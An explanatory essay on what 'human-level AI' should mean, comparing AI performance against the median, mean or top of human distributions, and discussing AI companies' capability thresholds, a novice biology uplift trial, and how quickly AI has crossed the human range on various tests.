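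If an AI's skills are uneven, its minimum score also reaches the human median very late. A diagram quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* shows the first system to reach human level on every skill as far above that level on most of them. The invented AI would have to improve its worst skill by 1.64 standard deviations to reach the median. If all its other skills improved by the same amount, its total would then be higher than that of all but about 1 person in 3,000. Developers may work hardest on the weakest skill, which would make the gap smaller.

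### Could anyone do half of all jobs?

Another proposed test is based on jobs instead of mental faculties. An AI qualifies as AGI if it could replace more than half of the jobs people currently do. The argument is that an average human can do an average number of jobs after some training, so an AGI should be able to do the same.

One objection is that nobody could do half of all jobs, let alone do them as well as the people who have them now. The test would therefore identify a superhuman system but miss one with the general intelligence of a person. The argument for the test also contains a statistical error, because the average number of jobs people could learn need not be close to half of all jobs. If everyone could learn 15 jobs out of 100, the average would be 15.

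Whether the objection is right depends partly on how you count jobs. A person could plausibly learn to be a cashier, an office assistant or an assembly-line worker with a few weeks' training for each, and these occupations employ a great many people. Suppose ten easily learned occupations out of 100 employ 60% of all workers. Someone who could learn only those ten could do 60% of jobs but 10% of occupations. The first figure weights each occupation by the number of people in it, much as an average over words weights each writer by how much they wrote.

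Even on the more generous count, the test is much harder than being above the median on half of a list of skills, because the comparison group changes with each job. Someone who is better than most adults at both arithmetic and working with their hands still has to compete with accountants at accounting and dentists at dentistry.

The counter-argument is that an AI meant to stand in for many people shouldn't be judged against one person's range of skills. No employee has to be both an accountant and a dentist, because different people can do those jobs. But the same AI system can work in thousands of offices and clinics at once. If we are measuring how much of the workforce it could replace, its failure at dentistry counts even though most accountants can't do dentistry either.

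Before the current debate, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, according to *agi (disambiguation)*. He meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also reject the single educated adult as a standard, calling it "unnecessarily narrow" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are specialists who seem general only because they rarely notice what they can't do. They would rather judge an AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, with the aim of exceeding humans at anything important that humans do.

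Their argument supports asking for more than one person's range, but it doesn't show that a single system has to cover everything. A hundred specialised AI systems could replace as many workers as one versatile system. The half-of-all-jobs test is therefore a reasonable measure of economic reach but a poor measure of whether one system is as versatile as one person. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar distinction, describing its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system that scores 100 on its scale could still be unable to do most skilled jobs, as most well-educated adults are.

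## Which average fits which decision

Whether to compare an AI with the median, the mean or the best people depends on what the comparison is for. The table lists four common questions and the figure to use for each.

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How many people does the system outperform? | Its percentile |
| How much of a group's total output could it replace? | Its output divided by the group's mean |
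| Could it do what the best few people do? | Its place in the upper tail, such as above or below the 99th percentile |
| What could unskilled people do with its help? | The success rate of beginners who have the system, next to that of beginners who don't |

### Replacing a group of workers

Suppose 1,000 freelancers write product descriptions for a client. Their monthly output is lognormally distributed with σ = 1, and the descriptions are all equally good, so the client cares only about the total number.

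A system that matches the median freelancer outperforms half of the group, but 1,000 copies of it produce only 61% of what the 1,000 freelancers do, because at σ = 1 the median is 0.61 times the mean. To match the group's total, each copy has to match the mean, which means outperforming 69% of the freelancers. A client who needs the group's total output should therefore compare the system with the mean, while a freelancer who wants to know how many colleagues it outperforms should look at its percentile.

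The client can also run more copies. It takes about 1,650 median-level copies to replace the 1,000 freelancers, so the switch saves money if each copy costs less than 61% as much as the average freelancer.

The change in output also depends on which freelancers the system replaces. Replacing everyone cuts output by 39%. But the less productive half write only 16% of the descriptions, so if the client replaces just those 500 people with median-level copies, the copies write 30% of the old total and overall output rises by 14%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the client only knows who was slow last month, and some of that slowness was bad luck.

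In most ordinary jobs, where people's output is much closer together, none of this makes much difference.

### Work in which the best few matter most

Adding up people's output makes sense for product descriptions but often not for discoveries, because a thousand median-level attempts may all fail at a problem that needs someone far above the median. The best of 1,000 people drawn from the freelancers' distribution typically produces about 24 times as much as the median person, but a laboratory that depends on such a person can't replace them with 24 median colleagues if they all get stuck at the same point.

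80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, which summarises the review by Daniel and Todd, puts the top tenth's share of output between a third and almost everything in heavy-tailed fields such as science and start-ups. It adds that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several times. The size of the increase depends on how heavy the tail is. In a lognormal distribution, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies output by 2.2 if σ is 1 and by 5 if σ is 2. For an AI that does research, its place within the top fifth can therefore matter more than whether it has passed the median.

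When a heavy tail of outcomes comes from luck, the top performers are the wrong standard for judging an AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance. If start-ups worked like that, 1,000 companies run by a median-level AI would include as many huge successes as 1,000 run by randomly chosen founders. If success came entirely from the founder's ability, the AI's companies would include none. Real fields lie somewhere between the two. Success probably depends more on ability in science than in start-ups, since early performance predicts scientists' lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

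An AI's results also vary from run to run, and its users can keep the best one. Suppose a system's typical result is as good as the median person's, and its results vary with a σ of 0.5, half the spread among people. The best of 1,000 runs would then be about five times as good as the median person's result, which is near the 95th percentile of people. This helps only if someone can tell which run is the best, which is easier for mathematical proofs that software can check than for short stories that an editor has to read.

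### What beginners can do with help

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards each threshold requires. Several thresholds refer to a kind of person. A threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for "novice" actors, and measures the help they get relative to the tools available in 2021.

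Judging whether an AI has reached such a threshold requires comparing people who have the AI with similar people who don't, rather than ranking the AI against biologists. The relevant measures are the success rate and the number of people who might try, not the median beginner's result. If 2 beginners in 1,000 would succeed at something dangerous on their own and 6 in 1,000 would succeed with the AI's help, the number of successes triples even though the median beginner fails in both cases.

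*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports success rates of this kind from a randomized trial. The participants were 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Of these, 76 could use the internet without AI, and 77 could use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. They worked alone for up to eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models.

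Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial gives no evidence that AI raised the completion rate, but it can't rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

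Other measures were somewhat more favourable to AI. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. The estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many stages.

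The participants resemble the people described in Anthropic's threshold, though many had not yet finished a degree. But the threshold also covers groups, and everyone in the trial worked alone. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real project harder than the tasks suggest. On the other hand, models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

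Tests on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high with AI. The exception was a test with long written answers, where beginners did about equally well with and without AI.

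Before the laboratory trial, leading models had already outscored experts on written biology tests. Those scores might suggest that AI would also help beginners greatly in the laboratory, and forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

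### Thresholds that refer to a worker

OpenAI also has a "High" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. "Highly performant" suggests a standard above the median mid-career engineer, but OpenAI gives no percentile.

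Since this threshold is about the effect on a whole company's research, the total matters more than the typical researcher's experience. Suppose nine researchers produce 5 units of progress each and a tenth produces 50. An assistant that doubles the output of only the first nine raises the total by 47%, while one that doubles the output of only the tenth raises it by 53%. The median researcher's output doubles in the first case and doesn't change in the second, so a survey of how much faster the typical researcher works could miss most of the effect.

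A model can pass one human threshold and fall short of another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices. None reaches the "High" level for AI research. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defines these levels, so the definitions may change (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

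Anthropic has raised its threshold for automated AI research above entry-level work. A March 2025 version of its policy had a separate threshold for fully automating "entry-level AI research work" (Anthropic, 2026, change log). A system could meet that threshold and still be well below the company's median researcher. Under the July 2026 policy, one way to reach the threshold is to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

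The second standard is about a group's total output, so the mean is the natural comparison. If output adds up and one copy of the system costs as much as one employee, median-level copies could meet the standard at σ = 1, where it takes 1.65 copies to replace each employee, but not at σ = 2, where it takes 7.4. If the company instead depends on ideas that only a few of its researchers would have, no number of median-level copies is enough.

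Anthropic also has a second weapons threshold, for novel weapons, set at the upper tail of human ability. It concerns AI that could substitute for one of a small number of "world-leading specialists", perhaps a few hundred people in all. Anthropic therefore needs evidence about beginners, its own staff and the world's best specialists, and a single "human-level" score would not show which thresholds a model had reached.

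### How far the best people are from the rest

If the best people were only slightly better than the typical person, it would hardly matter which of them an AI had to match. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has drawn intelligence as a line on which a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side, with a chimpanzee and a mouse far below them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar picture. Part of their reasoning is that human brains differ far less from one another than from the brains of other animals. If so, an AI as capable as the "village idiot" might need little extra engineering to become as capable as Einstein.

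AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues for a much wider range. On most tasks, some people can do almost nothing, and others fall everywhere between them and the world champion. Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both groups had already chosen their field, so the range for everyone is presumably wider.

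One good reply from defenders of the narrow picture is that some of the examples are circular. The median person couldn't have invented general relativity, but people pick such examples because only one person managed it, and they would seem just as impressive if the whole human range were tiny. Another good reply is that much of the gap comes from training. Most people a thousand years ago couldn't write, and schools changed that without changing anyone's brain at birth. The psychologist David Wechsler also found in 1935 that where an ability has a natural unit, the best person in a thousand often does only two or three times as well as the worst.

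The answer also depends on the scale. In a 1960s experiment, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The difference in trials between the children and the best humans (622) is slightly smaller than the difference between the monkeys and the children (710). But the ratio is larger, since the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. The experiment could therefore support either view of which gap is larger. Comparing small children with the best humans also mixes up age and talent.

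AI Impacts doubts that the range of human ability reveals much about how fast AI will improve. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ noticeably in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Similarly, a random fault can make one car slower than another of the same model, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to build a faster model.

### How long AI takes to cross the range

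The time AI has taken to go from ordinary to top human performance is more informative. The first four rows of the table come from AI Impacts, and the last two from the ARC-AGI results described earlier.

| Test | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo 1300 | Elo 2800, the world champion's level | About 40 years |
| Checkers | A respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
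| Go | Beginner | Most of the way to the top professionals | About 25 years |
| Jeopardy! | Weaker champions | Above the best champion (2011) | 2–3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, when the average person gets about 60% | 91% | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% | Fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels | 6 months |

The times are not fully comparable. The Jeopardy! row covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least ten years. The two ARC-AGI rows end above the average person but not necessarily above the best person. The chess figure comes from a chart drawn before 1993, so its last part was a forecast, although AI Impacts considers it roughly right.

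Still, the recent crossings are far quicker than the old ones. The programs that took decades to master board games improved through specialised programming and faster computers. Companies now improve general models that get better at many tasks together, so a model may already have most of the skills that a new puzzle test requires. Some skills, especially physical ones, may not follow the same pattern. AI Impacts cites a robotics researcher's estimate that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level in 20 years, though that estimate is old.

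The choice of average matters less for long-term decisions when an AI system improves quickly. Among the freelancers, the mean is 1.65 times the median, and the 99th percentile is about 10 times the median. A system whose output doubles every three months would go from the median to the mean in about two months, and from the median to the 99th percentile in ten. A student starting a four-year degree in copywriting would see it pass all three levels before graduating, so it would hardly matter which one a newspaper meant by "human level". If output doubled every three years, the same steps would take about two years and ten years, and strong writers might stay ahead for most of a decade.

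The choice of average still matters to a client deciding who will write next month's descriptions. It also matters for safety thresholds, because a company needs safeguards ready when a model reaches the first dangerous level, which may be far below the best humans. If models cross the human range quickly, a lower bar such as the median gives a useful early warning. A company that waits for a model to match its best researchers before building safeguards may have only a few months to build them.

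### Whether to drop "human level"

Some people would rather stop using the term "human level". In a discussion of *Taboo human level intelligence* on LessWrong, one participant argues that it suggests a single kind of ability and a threshold at which everything changes, although human level is not such a threshold. AI systems are usually far better than people at some things and worse at others, so a system may be skilled enough to be dangerous or useful while still below human level on many tests.

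AI can also get the same result as people by a different route. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but made up for it by looking through far more moves. Some top Go programs beat professionals in normal games but had a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. An AI's lack of some human skill is therefore not very reassuring unless the outcome people fear requires that skill.

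The alternative is to state directly what a system can do. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, called for clearer milestones in January 2026, while rejecting the claim that AGI had already arrived. Some safety thresholds already take this form. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met either by AI that replaces its staff or by a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused it. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Neither speed test requires identifying a typical researcher, but both still compare AI with people indirectly, because the baseline is how fast people made progress with little help from AI.

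Defenders of "human level" reply that people need a familiar comparison. A statement like "the system translates 40 pages an hour with six errors" means little to someone who doesn't know how fast and accurately translators work. In the same LessWrong discussion, another participant accepts most of the criticism but would keep the term for hypothetical systems that are neither clearly worse nor clearly better than people across a broad range of abilities. Such a system may never exist, since AI might always be ahead in some areas and behind in others. The term is also useful shorthand in policy debates about the distant future, but becomes less useful as AI approaches that level.

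One compromise is a more precise human comparison. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* quotes the researcher Richard Ngo's proposal to compare AI with experts working under a time limit. A "t-AGI" outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t, so a one-hour AGI would have to beat most experts who have an hour. This definition specifies both the time limit and the statistic, since beating most experts means performing above their median. Somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert and which tasks to include.

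People will probably keep comparing AI with humans when they make important decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". To turn that into a rule, someone would have to decide whether "people" means a typical person, the best experts, or everyone working together with their own AI tools. A system could be far above the first standard and still well below the third.

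The direct statement and the human comparison work best together. A report can give the task and the result first, and then the comparison, with the population, the statistic and the uncertainty. For the accounting tasks in the earlier section on measurement, "AI is better than the average accountant" would become:

"Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on every attempt at four accounting tasks, higher than any of the 12 licensed accountants tested. If those 12 were a random sample of the profession, we can be 95% confident that it would outperform at least 78% of licensed accountants on these tasks."
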